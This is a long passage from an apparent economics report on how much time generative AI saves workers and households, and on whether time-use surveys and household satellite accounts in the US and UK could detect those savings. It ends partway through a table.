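In the 2025 version of the study, users reported saving 2.8 per cent of their working time on average, according to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*. The records would have shown a fall of more than 2 per cent in hours if users had spent all of that time working shorter recorded hours, and a rise in pay if it had kept pace with the time saved. But the records don't show how much workers produced, and the economists had company revenue only up to 2022,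 so employers or customers may have gained from extra output that never reached workers' pay.

Humlum and Vestergaard asked AI users what they did with the time they saved, and 85 per cent said they moved on to other job tasks. About 30 per cent spent more time on the task AI had sped up, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. People could give more than one answer, so these figures don't show how users divided the saved time. The other job tasks may also add little to what the employer sells.

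Some of the time saved goes into new work that AI creates. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12 per cent of users said chatbots had given them extra work. Reviewing AI output for quality, ethics and compliance made up 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting AI tools into the workplace 26 per cent.

Evidence from South Korea suggests that more of the saved time becomes slack. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. They asked separately about total hours at work and hours actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. People who had used generative AI for work in the past week said it had cut their actual working time by 3.8 per cent on average. Across all workers, the reduction was 1.4 per cent. About half of users saved almost no time, while a small group saved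 more than a fifth of their working time.

Suh and Oh also asked users how much they produced, compared with a level of 100 before they used AI. The correlation between time saved and the reported increase in output was 0.008, which is practically zero. It should have been positive if saved time became output. Breaks and idle time grew by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work. Users who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even at the same level of output.

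Suh and Oh conclude from this that workers take the gains mainly as leisure on the job, but their figures support a weaker claim. If workers spend at least 70 per cent of their time at work actually working, a 3.8 per cent cut in that working time frees at least 2.7 percentage points of the total, and the growth in breaks accounts for less than half of the time freed. The correlation also shows only that the workers who saved the most time did not report the biggest output gains, and doesn't show whether output rose on average.

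The Danish and Korean results may differ because of how the economists asked. Danish workers had to say outright, in a survey from the national statistics office, that they used the time they saved for breaks, and some may not have wanted to admit it. In Korea, the economists calculated slack from separate answers about hours, so respondents didn't have to describe themselves as idle. If this explains the gap, the Danish figure of under 10 per cent is too low, but neither survey can show whether it does.

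AI could also lengthen the working day. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for everything they did the day before. The main analysis covers 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology industry. The paper scores each occupation's exposure to AI by how closely descriptions of the job's tasks match the text of AI patents.

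After ChatGPT's release, the weekly hours of people in occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure rose by 3.75 relative to those at the 25th percentile. Over the whole period, the same gap in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. About half of that remained when the economists looked only at changes within occupations. More exposed workers also had less leisure, mainly because they spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling.

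Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations for the increase in working hours. When AI makes an hour of work more valuable, people have a reason to work more hours. AI also makes it easier for employers to monitor staff. Among jobs that people could do remotely, hours rose more after 2020 in those more exposed to AI monitoring. Finally, workers with little bargaining power can't turn higher productivity into time off. Hours rose more where a few employers dominated hiring, and where strong competition between companies passed the gains on to customers.

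These results are hard to reconcile with the Danish records. The main difference is that Jiang and colleagues measure the kind of job a person has, not whether that person uses AI. If use of generative AI in 2023 were 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations, use alone could explain the gap of 3.75 hours only if each additional user worked 12.5 more hours a week, which is implausible. Monitoring could affect people who never use AI, but the pattern over the full period goes back to 2004, when few workers had any contact with AI. Highly exposed occupations probably differ in other ways that affect hours. The Danish study measures actual use, so it is the better guide to the effects of chatbots by the end of 2024, although its records may miss unpaid evening work.

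### Which uses of saved time GDP records

GDP rises when a worker uses saved time to produce something the employer sells, but not when the worker takes a break. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, also depends on how many hours statisticians record.

A hypothetical designer makes 20 brochures in a 40-hour week, and her employer sells them all. AI then lets her make the same 20 in 38 hours. The table shows what the statistics would record, assuming the price of a brochure stays the same.

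| What she does with the time | Brochures | Recorded hours | Her contribution to GDP | Output per recorded hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes more brochures | 21 | 40 | +5% | +5% |
| Does internal tasks that add nothing to sales | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes longer breaks | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes home early, and her employer records it | 20 | 38 | 0 | +5% |
| Works 42 hours, and her employer records it | 22 | 42 | +10% | +5% |
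| Works 42 hours, but her employer records 40 | 22 | 40 | +10% | +10% |

The designer is better off when she takes longer breaks, but neither statistic changes. GDP rises the most in the last two rows, but part of the increase comes from two hours of her free time, which GDP doesn't subtract. When her employer doesn't record those hours, the statistics also make AI look twice as effective as it is.

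Most Danish users say they move on to other tasks, which could put them in either of the first two rows. The Korean results point partly to the third. If Jiang and colleagues are right, some workers are in the last two. An economy that saves 2.2 per cent of its working hours could therefore show a rise in measured productivity of anywhere from zero to a little over 2 per cent, or more if people also work unrecorded hours.

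Time saved on unpaid chores, like the four hours the second household gained in the tax example, shows up directly only in records of how people spend their days.

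## Can time-use surveys detect the change?

Time-use surveys are the main official record of unpaid work and leisure, but as they stand they would probably miss most of what AI does at home. They are too small to detect a saving of a minute or two a day across the population. Interviewers also sort time by its purpose, so half an hour with a chatbot is recorded the same way as half an hour of paperwork or web browsing. The United States plans to add questions about AI in 2027, which would fix part of the problem.

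### How a time diary works

A time diary is a record of everything a person did over a day, with start and end times. The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) has collected them since January 2003. Census Bureau interviewers do the fieldwork for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agency that also publishes the US unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey* describes the procedure:

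1. Each month, staff select about 2,050 households that have just finished a series of interviews for the government's monthly labour survey. From each household they choose one person aged 15 or over.
2. They assign that person a day of the week, and an interviewer phones the day after. If nobody answers, the interviewer tries again on the same weekday for up to eight weeks.
3. The interviewer goes through the day with the person, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and asks how long each activity lasted. If the person was doing two things at once, the interviewer records only the main one, or the first one mentioned if the person can't choose.
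4. A different interviewer gives each activity a six-digit code. The first two digits are one of 17 major categories, and the next four narrow it down. Code 020902, for example, is household activities (02), household management (09), organisation and planning (02).

The published average for an activity is a weighted mean. Statisticians multiply each person's time by a weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights. People who didn't do the activity that day count as zero. Half the diaries cover weekends, which make up only two-sevenths of the week, so a weekday diary gets about two and a half times the weight of a weekend one.

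### What Americans did with their time in 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) gives averages for 2025 from about 6,100 interviews. Work averages only 3.32 hours a day because the figures cover everyone aged 15 and over on all seven days of the week.

| Activity | All (hours a day) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household activities | 1.99 | 1.58 | 2.38 |
| Shopping and using services | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
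| Caring for people in the household | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Caring for people outside it | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Work and work-related | 3.32 | 3.82 | 2.84 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.16 | 5.58 | 4.76 |

Household activities include cooking, cleaning, gardening, repairs and paperwork. The three rows below add up to 3.32 hours, the same as for work. This total slightly overstates unpaid work because the shopping row includes time at the hairdresser's or the doctor's.

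The *American Time Use Survey* does pick up big changes in daily life. The share of employed people who did some work at home on the days they worked rose from 24 per cent in 2019 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2020) to 34 per cent in 2022 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2023). It was 35 per cent in 2025, so almost all of the change came before ChatGPT's release.

The year 2022 is a better starting point than 2019 for detecting an effect of AI, because a comparison that starts in 2019 mixes the effects of home working with those of chatbots. Someone who works at home can, for example, put on a load of washing between meetings. The year 2020 is worse than either, because the pandemic stopped interviews in the spring and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had to change its weighting method.

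The 2025 figures also lack diaries for the 43 days from 30 September to 11 November, because the federal government shut down on 1 October and interviewers made no calls until 13 November. Statisticians reweighted the diaries from 12 November to 30 December, seven weeks that include Thanksgiving and Christmas, to represent the whole quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that time use has varied little between seasons in the past, but says it cannot measure the effect of the gap.

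The shutdown explains only part of the small sample. The agency had expected about 8,520 interviews a year, assuming 35.7 per cent of eligible people would respond. Losing 43 days would cut that to roughly 7,500. The remaining shortfall suggests fewer people are agreeing to take part, unless the agency also drew a smaller sample. If people with busy days are harder to reach, and AI changes how busy people are, the averages could drift in ways that weighting does not correct.

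### How coders would file a chatbot session

None of the 17 major categories is for using a computer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Coding Rules* (2025) classify computer use by its purpose. The bureau's *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* (2025), the list of codes with examples, already treats voice assistants this way. Making a shopping list on Amazon's Alexa is coded as household planning, ordering groceries through it as grocery shopping, and listening to the news on it as listening to the radio.

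By the same rules, time with a chatbot would scatter across the survey:

| What the person used the chatbot for | Code | Major heading in the published results |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the week's meals | 020902 | Household activities |
| Filling out a tax form | 020901 | Household activities |
| Comparing car prices | 070201 | Purchasing goods and services |
| Writing an essay for a degree course | 060301 | Education |
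| Updating a CV | 050401 | Work and work-related |
| Writing a story for fun | 120313 | Leisure and sports |
| Can't or won't say | 120308 | Leisure and sports |

The last row could bias the results, because some chores would be counted as leisure. If someone says only that they were "on ChatGPT" and the interviewer gets no more detail, the time counts as leisure computer use, even if they were sorting out a gas bill.

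AI companions fit the activity codes badly. The codes define socialising as talking face to face, so a conversation with a chatbot wouldn't count. The nearest example is an online chat room, which is coded as leisure computer use. But coders treat text messages like telephone calls and group instant messages with household e-mail, so the code for a chatbot conversation might depend on which word the person used to describe it.

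Time spent on games and leisure computer use rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025. The total includes social media, board games and video games, and the survey's activity codes don't show how much of the increase, if any, involved AI.

### What the diaries leave out

Much chatbot use happens while people are doing something else. If someone asks a chatbot how long to roast a chicken while cooking, the diary will show only cooking. Childcare is the only secondary activity that ATUS interviewers ask about, so the survey also misses a quick question asked while watching television. Television takes up 2.61 hours of the average day, so a lot of phone use could go unrecorded.

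Diaries may miss short activities even when the person was doing nothing else. The agency is developing an online version of the diary. Williams and Kaplan (2024) report in *Submission of Materials for ATUS Time and Activity Recall Research* that people in earlier tests sometimes left out activities that were brief or seemed unimportant. Respondents typically listed 14 to 17 activities for the day, so a two-minute exchange with a chatbot could easily be left out. Moving the diary online would also make years harder to compare, since a drop in recorded short chores could come from the new format.

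A time-use survey can miss a chatbot session and still detect the change if the chore the session replaced also disappears from the diary. If an AI agent fills in an insurance claim while its user watches a film, the diary would correctly show a film and no paperwork, and the time recorded on household tasks would fall. The change is harder to detect when people spend the same time on a task and get more out of it. If a parent spends 40 minutes planning a holiday in both 2022 and 2026, the diary entries would be identical even if the 2026 trip was cheaper and better.

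ATUS also interviews only one person in each household. If one partner takes over paying the bills because a chatbot has made it easy, the survey can't detect the switch. It can show only whether men's and women's average times on the chore have changed.

European surveys record more about each moment. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates the Harmonised European Time Use Surveys, whose guidelines have people fill in their own diaries in ten-minute slots, with a column for a second activity. The UK Time Use Survey of 2014–15 asked everyone in the household aged eight or over to keep a diary for two days. The diary also had columns for whether the person was using a smartphone, tablet or computer and how much they were enjoying themselves.

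A diary like the British one could show that someone was cooking with a phone in hand and whether they liked cooking more than before, but not whether they were using a chatbot or a recipe site. The larger drawback is that the European rounds come about once a decade, around 2000, 2010 and 2020. The UK's Office for National Statistics has run shorter online diaries since 2020, including some after ChatGPT's release, which are more useful for tracking a fast change. American diaries are less detailed but come every year.

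### How large a saving would have to be

About 16 per cent of the households in Blank and colleagues' browsing records had tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024. If the same share of people each saved ten minutes a day on household activities, the average time everyone spends on them would fall by 1.6 minutes (0.16 × 10), from 119.4 minutes a day to 117.8.

Whether time-use surveys could detect this change depends on the standard error, which measures how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average by chance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics generally tests at the 90 per cent confidence level, so a change has to be larger than 1.645 times its standard error to count as statistically significant.

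We can calculate the smallest possible standard error from the published averages. On an average day, 80.9 per cent of people did some household activity, and they spent an average of 147.6 minutes on it. Variation is smallest if each of them spent exactly 147.6 minutes and everyone else spent none, which gives a standard deviation of 147.6 × √(0.809 × 0.191), or 58 minutes. Dividing by the square root of 6,100 interviews gives a standard error of 0.74 minutes. The standard error of the difference between two such years is √2 times as large, or 1.05 minutes, and 1.645 times that is 1.7 minutes.

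So a fall of 1.6 minutes would not stand out even if everyone who did chores spent the same amount of time on them. Since some people spend ten minutes and others all day, it is more realistic to assume that the standard deviation among those who do an activity is about as large as their average. The table shows the smallest change between two years that would pass the test under that assumption.

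| Activity | Average in 2025 (minutes a day) | Smallest change that passes (minutes) | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All household activities | 119 | 4.3 | 4% |
| Household management | 10 | 1.0 | 9% |
| Shopping for goods | 18 | 1.2 | 7% |
| Homework and research | 12 | 2.0 | 16% |

The true thresholds are probably somewhat higher, because uneven weights make an average less precise. To lower the threshold for all household activities to 1.6 minutes, statisticians would need about 44,000 diaries in each period, which would take seven years of interviews per period at the 2025 rate. Even then, a true fall of 1.6 minutes would go undetected about half the time.

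The second row is more promising. Household management covers planning, paperwork and personal finance, the chores a chatbot can help with most. Few people do any on a given day, so the average is small and varies less from sample to sample. If the whole 1.6-minute saving came from household management, the survey would probably detect it. But the average person spends only ten minutes a day on household management, so a typical user would have to stop doing it entirely to save that much. More likely, people save less than ten minutes a day or spread the saving over shopping, cooking and children's homework, where it is harder to detect.

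Wider use would make detection easier. By the second quarter of 2026, about 55 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI outside work. If the same share of everyone over 15 saved ten minutes a day, average time spent on all household activities would fall by 5.5 minutes, which should be visible in the survey. If they saved five minutes, the fall would be 2.75 minutes, which is probably too small to detect. No change in the next few years of data would be evidence against very large time savings at home, but not against moderate ones.

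An ageing population can also hide small changes. People aged 25 to 34 average 1.58 hours of household activities a day, and people over 65 about 2.7. If two per cent of the population moved from the younger group to the older, the average would rise by 1.4 minutes even if nobody changed their habits, nearly cancelling the 1.6-minute saving. Researchers can adjust for age, and they need to do so before interpreting changes this small.

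### What happened when home appliances spread

Time diaries would have been a poor measure of past improvements in household technology. In the twentieth century, American homes acquired running water, electricity, gas cookers, washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators, but the time people spent on housework fell much less than one would expect from such large improvements.

In the 1970s, the sociologist Joann Vanek compared surveys of women without paid jobs and found that they spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan suggested that the hours had not fallen because many of the new machines replaced work that other people had done. Men and children had chopped wood and carried water, and servants, laundresses and commercial laundries had washed clothes. The washing machine brought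 the laundry back into the house, where the wife did it alone. Standards also rose, as families changed clothes and sheets more often and expected cleaner floors and more varied meals.

Valerie Ramey's *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009) estimates that women of working age spent about 6 hours a week less on home production in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours a week less by 2005. Men spent 13 hours a week more in 2005 than in 1900. Averaged over the whole population, time spent on home production rose slightly. The early figures are the weakest, because early surveys covered particular groups, such as farm wives, and Ramey had to adjust them to represent everyone.

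The larger fall in women's housework hours came after 1965, when many homes already had the main appliances, and when more women were taking paid jobs and having fewer children. This timing counts against the view that machines save time. Other economists, including Jeremy Greenwood, argue that appliances made much of the move into paid work possible. If so, the machines did save time, but the savings appeared decades later, in the data on paid work.

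Judged by hours of housework in 1965, the washing machine seemed to have achieved very little, although families had far more clean clothes for the same effort. Time-use surveys could miss AI's gains in the same way if people respond to easier meal planning by planning better meals, or to easier form-filling by contesting more bills. Steady hours, like the unchanged time that households adopting ChatGPT spent on productive browsing, are consistent with either no gain or a large one. Official accounts that value unpaid work by the hours it takes can't distinguish between these cases either.

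The comparison with washing machines is limited because someone still has to load the machine and hang up the clothes, whereas an AI agent could take over some paperwork completely. But most household time goes to physical work, which a chatbot cannot do. Housework and food preparation together take 1.27 of the 1.99 hours.

### The planned questions about AI

On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) published a proposal to add questions about AI to the ATUS, and it took comments until 8 September. The text of the notice, which the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) reproduces, sets January 2027 as the start and two years as the length. The agency wants to find out:

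- whether people have used AI tools;
- which tasks they use them for;
- how use differs between demographic groups and occupations;
- how use relates to time spent on work, education, household production and leisure.

The last item is new. According to the notice, no federal survey links a person's use of AI to a detailed record of their day. The Real-Time Population Survey and the Census Bureau surveys that ask about AI don't include a diary, and the ATUS, which does, has no questions about AI.

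Asking respondents whether they use AI would make savings much easier to find, because researchers could compare users with non-users instead of averaging the effect over the whole population. If two years produced 12,200 diaries and half the respondents used AI, a difference in household time of a little over four minutes would be detectable. A saving of ten minutes per user would be easy to see.

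Even if the surveys find that people who use AI do less housework, AI may not be the cause. As with the browsing records, these people may differ from non-users in other ways, and might have done less housework anyway. The module would also begin four years after ChatGPT's release, so there will be no diaries with AI questions from before then to compare with. The exact wording matters a lot too, since asking whether someone used AI on the day the diary covers would be far more helpful than asking whether they have ever used it.

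FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported in July that the agency was still seeking clearance for the questions from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that must approve federal surveys. The comment period comes before clearance, so the January date is not guaranteed. If the agency keeps to its usual timetable, results for 2027 would come out in mid-2028.

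The questions also might not continue after two years. Sponsors pay for the extra modules on the ATUS, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has said it can't afford to run its module on leave and flexible working regularly without a sponsor.

### How a change of wording could spoil the series

Survey answers about AI are very sensitive to how the questions are asked, as Bick and colleagues' experiment with question order showed. The Census Bureau's survey of businesses, sent every two weeks, is a more dramatic case. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces two changes to the survey's AI question in a year.

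Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms in the survey whether they had used AI in producing goods or services. Around 12 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees said yes in September 2025. The Bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and by February 2026 the figure was about 30 per cent. Some of that rise may have been real, but nobody can separate it from the effect of the broader question. With the same broader wording, the figure had reached about 40 per cent by October 2026.

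The second change came on 19 October 2026. Following Executive Order 14434, which President Trump issued in September, the survey now asks whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. The list of examples also changed. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft e-mails might have reported using AI but hesitate over "Super Intelligence". The note should limit the confusion, and firms that answered the survey twelve weeks earlier will remember the old term.

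The risk for the time-use survey is greater, because its respondents answer only once and many will never have heard AI called by the new name. The July proposal uses the term "Artificial Intelligence (AI)", but the agency wrote it before the order. If interviewers ask people in 2027 whether they have used super intelligence, someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe that morning could honestly say no. Researchers would then count that person as a non-user, and their comparison would understate any difference in how users and non-users spend their time. If the wording changes partway through the two years, answers from before and after the change will not be comparable.

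## Would official accounts of household work register AI?

The official US account of household work would mostly record AI's help with chores as a loss, because it values unpaid work mainly by the hours people spend on it. A job that takes half as long counts for half as much. The British account avoids this error for many services by pricing them at what they would cost to buy, but it leaves out the paperwork and planning that a chatbot can help with most.

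### How a satellite account values unpaid work

A satellite account is an official supplement to the national accounts that values something GDP leaves out. BEA's account of household production treats each home as a small firm that sells cooking, cleaning and childcare to the people who live there. The firm makes no profit, so its output is worth exactly what it costs to produce. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, gives the formula:

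value added = W × L + R × K

- L is the hours of unpaid work, which come from the American Time Use Survey.
- W is the hourly wage of a general-purpose domestic worker, whom the household could hire instead.
- K is the stock of durable goods that the household uses for the work, such as cookers and cars.
- R is the yearly cost of using each dollar's worth of those goods.

*Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* (Kanal and Kornegay, 2019) explains that R is depreciation plus the return that households earn on their savings, which a family gives up when it buys a cooker. If savings earn 4 per cent, a $1,000 cooker that lasts ten years adds about $140 a year, of which $100 is depreciation. Hours matter far more than durables, making up 72 per cent of the value of household production in 2017.

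Statisticians could instead value each hour at the person's own wage, since that is what the person gives up by not doing paid work. An hour of washing dishes would then count as $100 of output for a lawyer paid $100 an hour, but $15 for a cashier paid $15. If AI raised the lawyer's pay, the measured value of the lawyer's dishwashing would rise too. Coyle and Nakamura (2022), in *Time Use, Productivity, and Household-centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy*, point out that the gap between the two methods' estimates has widened because domestic workers' pay has fallen relative to the average wage. They also argue that the true value of an hour need not lie between the two estimates, since people can get more from a job than pay, or dislike it so much that the pay overstates what their time is worth.

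Even among replacement wages, the choice of wage changes the estimate a lot. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *5 new insights into unpaid care* (2026) values unpaid care, including housework and shopping, at A$461.1 billion for the September quarter of 2025 using a separate replacement wage for each task, and at A$306 billion using the minimum wage.

In a third method, statisticians count what the household produced, multiply by the market price, and subtract the cost of the goods it used up. For laundry, they need the number of loads and the price of a wash, and the result is the same whether a load takes ten minutes of someone's time or an hour.

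### The size of household production in the United States

Household production added about $5.6 trillion of value in 2024, equal to about 19 per cent of GDP, or 16 per cent of extended GDP, which adds household production to GDP. *Unpaid Household Work*, a September 2026 study by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, gives a similar range of $5.6 trillion to $6.0 trillion. GAO calls this a minimum because it excludes time spent keeping an eye on children while doing something else.

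Household production accounts for a larger share of consumer spending, at 30 per cent of the extended total. BEA explains that this is partly because households produce only services for consumption, whereas GDP also includes investment and government services. Consumer spending also includes materials. Suppose a family cooks dinner with an hour of work valued at $20, $12 of groceries and $3 worth of use from its cooker and pans. The value added is $23, but the dinner counts as $35 of spending, which includes the groceries just as the price of a restaurant meal does.

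The spending figures are one of three things that Bridgman's 2026 expansion adds. Earlier editions gave only a single total for value added. The new one also divides the total among seven services:

| Service | Value added in 2024 ($ billion) | Share of value added | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1,370 | 24% | 38% |
| Housework | 1,046 | 19% | 15% |
| Household management | 989 | 18% | 14% |
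| Transport | 932 | 16% | 15% |
| Childcare | 667 | 12% | 9% |
| Shopping | 489 | 9% | 7% |
| Adult care | 155 | 3% | 2% |

Household management is the category most relevant to chatbots, but it covers gardening and home maintenance as well as paperwork and planning.

The third addition is extended use tables for 2003 and 2024. A use table shows which goods and services each industry buys to make its output. Bridgman adds household services as extra columns beside the closest market industry, so home cooking sits next to restaurants, and household management next to administrative and support firms. In 2024, households produced 52 per cent of the combined value added of household management and administrative and support firms. If people stopped paying for administrative help and did the work at home with a chatbot, the market column would shrink and the household column would grow. But the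 match is loose because tax preparers, for example, belong to professional services, which Bridgman doesn't pair with any household work.

Satellite accounts capture large shifts of this kind well. Kanal and Kornegay calculate that adding household production would have raised US GDP by 37 per cent in 1965 but only 23 per cent in 2017, using an older method that counted more durables. Much of the fall came from women taking paid jobs, a shift Coyle also describes. Including household production lowers average annual growth in GDP at current prices over those years from 6.5 to 6.3 per cent.

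### Why the British figure is so much larger

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) values most unpaid services by their output. Its *Household Satellite Account, UK*, released on 24 November 2026, puts these services at £1.5 trillion in 2024, or 52 per cent of GDP, and provisionally at £1.6 trillion in 2025. The 52 per cent share is nearly three times the American one, but the British don't necessarily do three times as much housework.

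The British and American accounts value cooking at similar shares of GDP, 4.4 and 4.7 per cent respectively, but differ widely on services such as transport. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) values transport at £458 billion, about 16 per cent of GDP, while the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) puts it at about 3 per cent. ONS values the miles people travel, partly using taxi fares, whereas BEA values the hours at a domestic worker's wage and excludes commuting. For childcare, ONS starts from all the hours in the year that children are not in school, nursery or other formal care, and applies childminders' prices. BEA counts only the hours when a diary lists childcare as the main activity.

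The British total also changes between releases when definitions change. A year earlier, ONS had put the 2023 figure at £1.7 trillion, or 61 per cent of GDP. It has since changed its rules on which purchases count as inputs to household work, which lowered the estimates going back to 2005. Revisions this large would make small effects of AI hard to find.

ONS still values cleaning, gardening, DIY and volunteering by multiplying hours by wages. Its definitions have no category for a household's own paperwork, planning or shopping, so a family that does its tax return with a chatbot would change the British total only through the effect on GDP. Financial News' *ONS halves data lag on broader income measure* (2026) reports that ONS is reviewing which unpaid services it counts, partly because AI lets households do more of what they may once have paid for.

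### What happens when AI halves the time

Suppose a household does two hours of chores, and a domestic worker would cost $20 an hour. AI then lets the household do the same chores in one hour.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 2 | 1 |
| Value in an hours-based account | $40 | $20 |
| Output per hour in an hours-based account | $20 | $20 |
| Value in an output-based account | $40 | $40 |
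| Output per hour in an output-based account | $20 | $40 |

The hours-based account shows half as much output and no gain in productivity. It can't show such a gain because it values an hour's work at the wage. The output-based account shows the same output and twice the productivity.

The error is worse when a household stops buying a service. In the earlier tax example, one household replaced a $300 tax preparer with three more hours of its own time, and another cut its own tax work from six hours to two. GAO values 3.72 hours of household work at about $70, or $19 an hour, the same rate used in that example.

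| Household | Gain to the household | GDP | GDP plus hours-based account | GDP plus output-based account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops its preparer | $243 | −$300 | −$243 | $0 |
| Already did its own return | $76 | $0 | −$76 | $0 |

The hours-based column equals the household's gain with the sign reversed, because it adds up the money and time spent on the tax return and so records any saving as a loss of output. The output-based column assumes that the account prices a home-made return at the preparer's fee. It measures the amount of work correctly, but the saved hours appear only in productivity and are not included in any total. As before, these are only first effects.

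In 2025, Americans spent about 199 minutes a day on unpaid work, about 10 of them on household paperwork and planning. If AI halved those 10 minutes and people used the time for leisure, measured household production would fall by roughly 2.5 per cent, or up to $140 billion a year, even though the same paperwork and planning got done.

Something like this may already have happened with shopping. Between 2003 and 2024, the household share of value added in retail fell from 30 to 21 per cent. Part of the fall is probably a real transfer of work, since delivery drivers now make trips that customers used to make. But part may come from people finding what they want faster online, which the account counts as less work done.

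Taylor (2025) presented British estimates that use the output-based alternative, and found that output per hour of unpaid household work grew at least as fast as market-sector productivity before the pandemic. Results since then are mixed, mostly because people do more cooking and make more clothes at home, which changes the average. To detect an effect of AI, researchers would have to separate it from changes like these.

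Valuing output at market prices can also mislead. If competition from free chatbots forced tax preparers to cut their fee from $300 to $100, the account would also value a return the household prepared itself at $100, although the return had not changed. Statisticians would need a price index to correct for this, and Kanal and Kornegay found no clear one for household production. Bridgman does not adjust for inflation either. He argues that this matters little for household shares as long as home and market versions of a service have the same price, but AI could invalidate that assumption by making paperwork cheaper at home than in an office.

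Measuring output by counting units can also mislead. ONS measures home cooking largely by calories, and measured output in 2025 was 29 per cent below its pre-pandemic level. ONS links the fall to people buying and eating fewer calories at home. If a chatbot helped a family plan smaller and healthier meals, the account would record less cooking.

### Why free software escapes the durables term

A washing machine enters the US account even when it saves time, because the household paid for it. A $700 machine adds $700 to K, and the account then adds the machine's depreciation and return every year. A free chatbot has no purchase price, so it adds nothing to K, however many hours it saves.

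The equipment people use to reach the chatbot doesn't count either. Bridgman leaves personal computers out of the durables term because people also use them for leisure. A $20 monthly subscription is a service rather than a durable good, and it isn't among the materials he adds to calculate spending, which are food, fuel and household supplies. It therefore stays in ordinary consumer spending, and nothing in the household account connects it to the chores it helps with. Bridgman judges that errors in allocating durables are unlikely to matter much, because household production relies mainly on labour. That is fair for cookers and cars, but software that replaces labour undermines this reasoning.

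### What would fix the accounts

International accounting rules don't yet solve the problem. *Time-use and economic activity* (Gershuny, 2025) criticises the 2025 SNA for keeping most household services outside the production boundary and for not separating what an activity produces from its other effects on people.

The UN's main remedy is to make household accounts more regular and more consistent. According to UN guidance for revising the SNA, the 2008 edition did not recommend a method for valuing unpaid work. In 2017 the UN Economic Commission for Europe published its *Guide on Valuing Unpaid Household Service Work*, to which BEA contributed. The UN guidance describes the input approach, which adds up the costs of labour, capital and materials, and the output approach. It recommends collecting time-use data at least every five years and ideally every quarter.

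Following this advice would help with timing but not necessarily with the flaw, since most countries use the input method, which *Households' invisible input to the economy* (Marszalek, 2025) describes as the agreed practice. Quarterly diaries would also need far more respondents. People spend ten minutes on household management, and if the American survey's 6,100 interviews a year were split into quarters, the smallest change it could detect between quarters would be about two minutes, twice what it can detect between years.

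Adding household paperwork to an output-based account would address the flaw directly. Statisticians would need to count the tax returns, insurance claims and holidays people arrange themselves, find a market price for each, and separately measure the hours spent on them to work out productivity. Tax authorities have records of who files without a paid preparer, but there is no similar record of the holidays people plan themselves.

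Britain also has a measure called gross inclusive income, which adds unpaid household services and services from nature to GDP. *Now we've created Inclusive Income, what do we do with it?*, from the British economic statistics research centre ESCoE, explains that combining paid and unpaid work shows whether activity has only moved between them, for example from driving oneself to using a ride-hailing service. Inclusive income per person grew by 0.6 per cent in 2025, compared with 0.9 per cent for GDP per person. ONS attributes the measure's weakness since the pandemic to subdued growth in unpaid household production. That subdued growth is poor evidence about AI, because ONS mostly counts physical services such as driving, cooking and childcare.

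### Valuing time itself

Coyle and Nakamura propose a more ambitious change based on Gary Becker's idea of full income, which treats all of a person's time as a resource, including paid work, unpaid work and leisure. Their accounts would combine data on how people spend the day, how they feel during each activity, and how much an extra hour is worth to them.

One proposed way to value an hour of leisure is to ask workers how much pay they would want for one more hour at a "neutral" job, which takes some concentration but isn't stressful. The gap between that amount and their actual hourly pay measures how pleasant or unpleasant their real job is.

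Suppose someone would want $19 for an hour of the neutral job and finds paperwork $6 an hour worse. Moving four hours from paperwork to leisure is then worth $100 (4 × $25), compared with $76 at the flat rate of $19. If the same person finds cooking $10 an hour better than the neutral job, an AI tool that saves an hour of cooking is worth only $9. An hours-based account would subtract $19 for each hour saved in either case.

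They also suggest measuring productivity in time. If a family needs six hours to reach a level of well-being that took eight the year before, its productivity has risen by a third. Because everyone has 24 hours a day, this measure gives rich and poor people equal weight, unlike measures based on how much people would pay.

The framework is much harder to apply than the existing accounts. People use rating scales differently. Coyle and Nakamura also describe an experiment in which people choosing between a cheap home with a long commute and a more expensive one with a short commute did not always pick the one they expected to make them happier. Economists led by Alan Krueger built a national index of unpleasant time but declined to put a dollar value on it. The diaries would also have to record phone use during other activities, which the American survey doesn't do.

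These approaches would deliver estimates for 2026 at very different times:

| Approach | Data needed | Estimates for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
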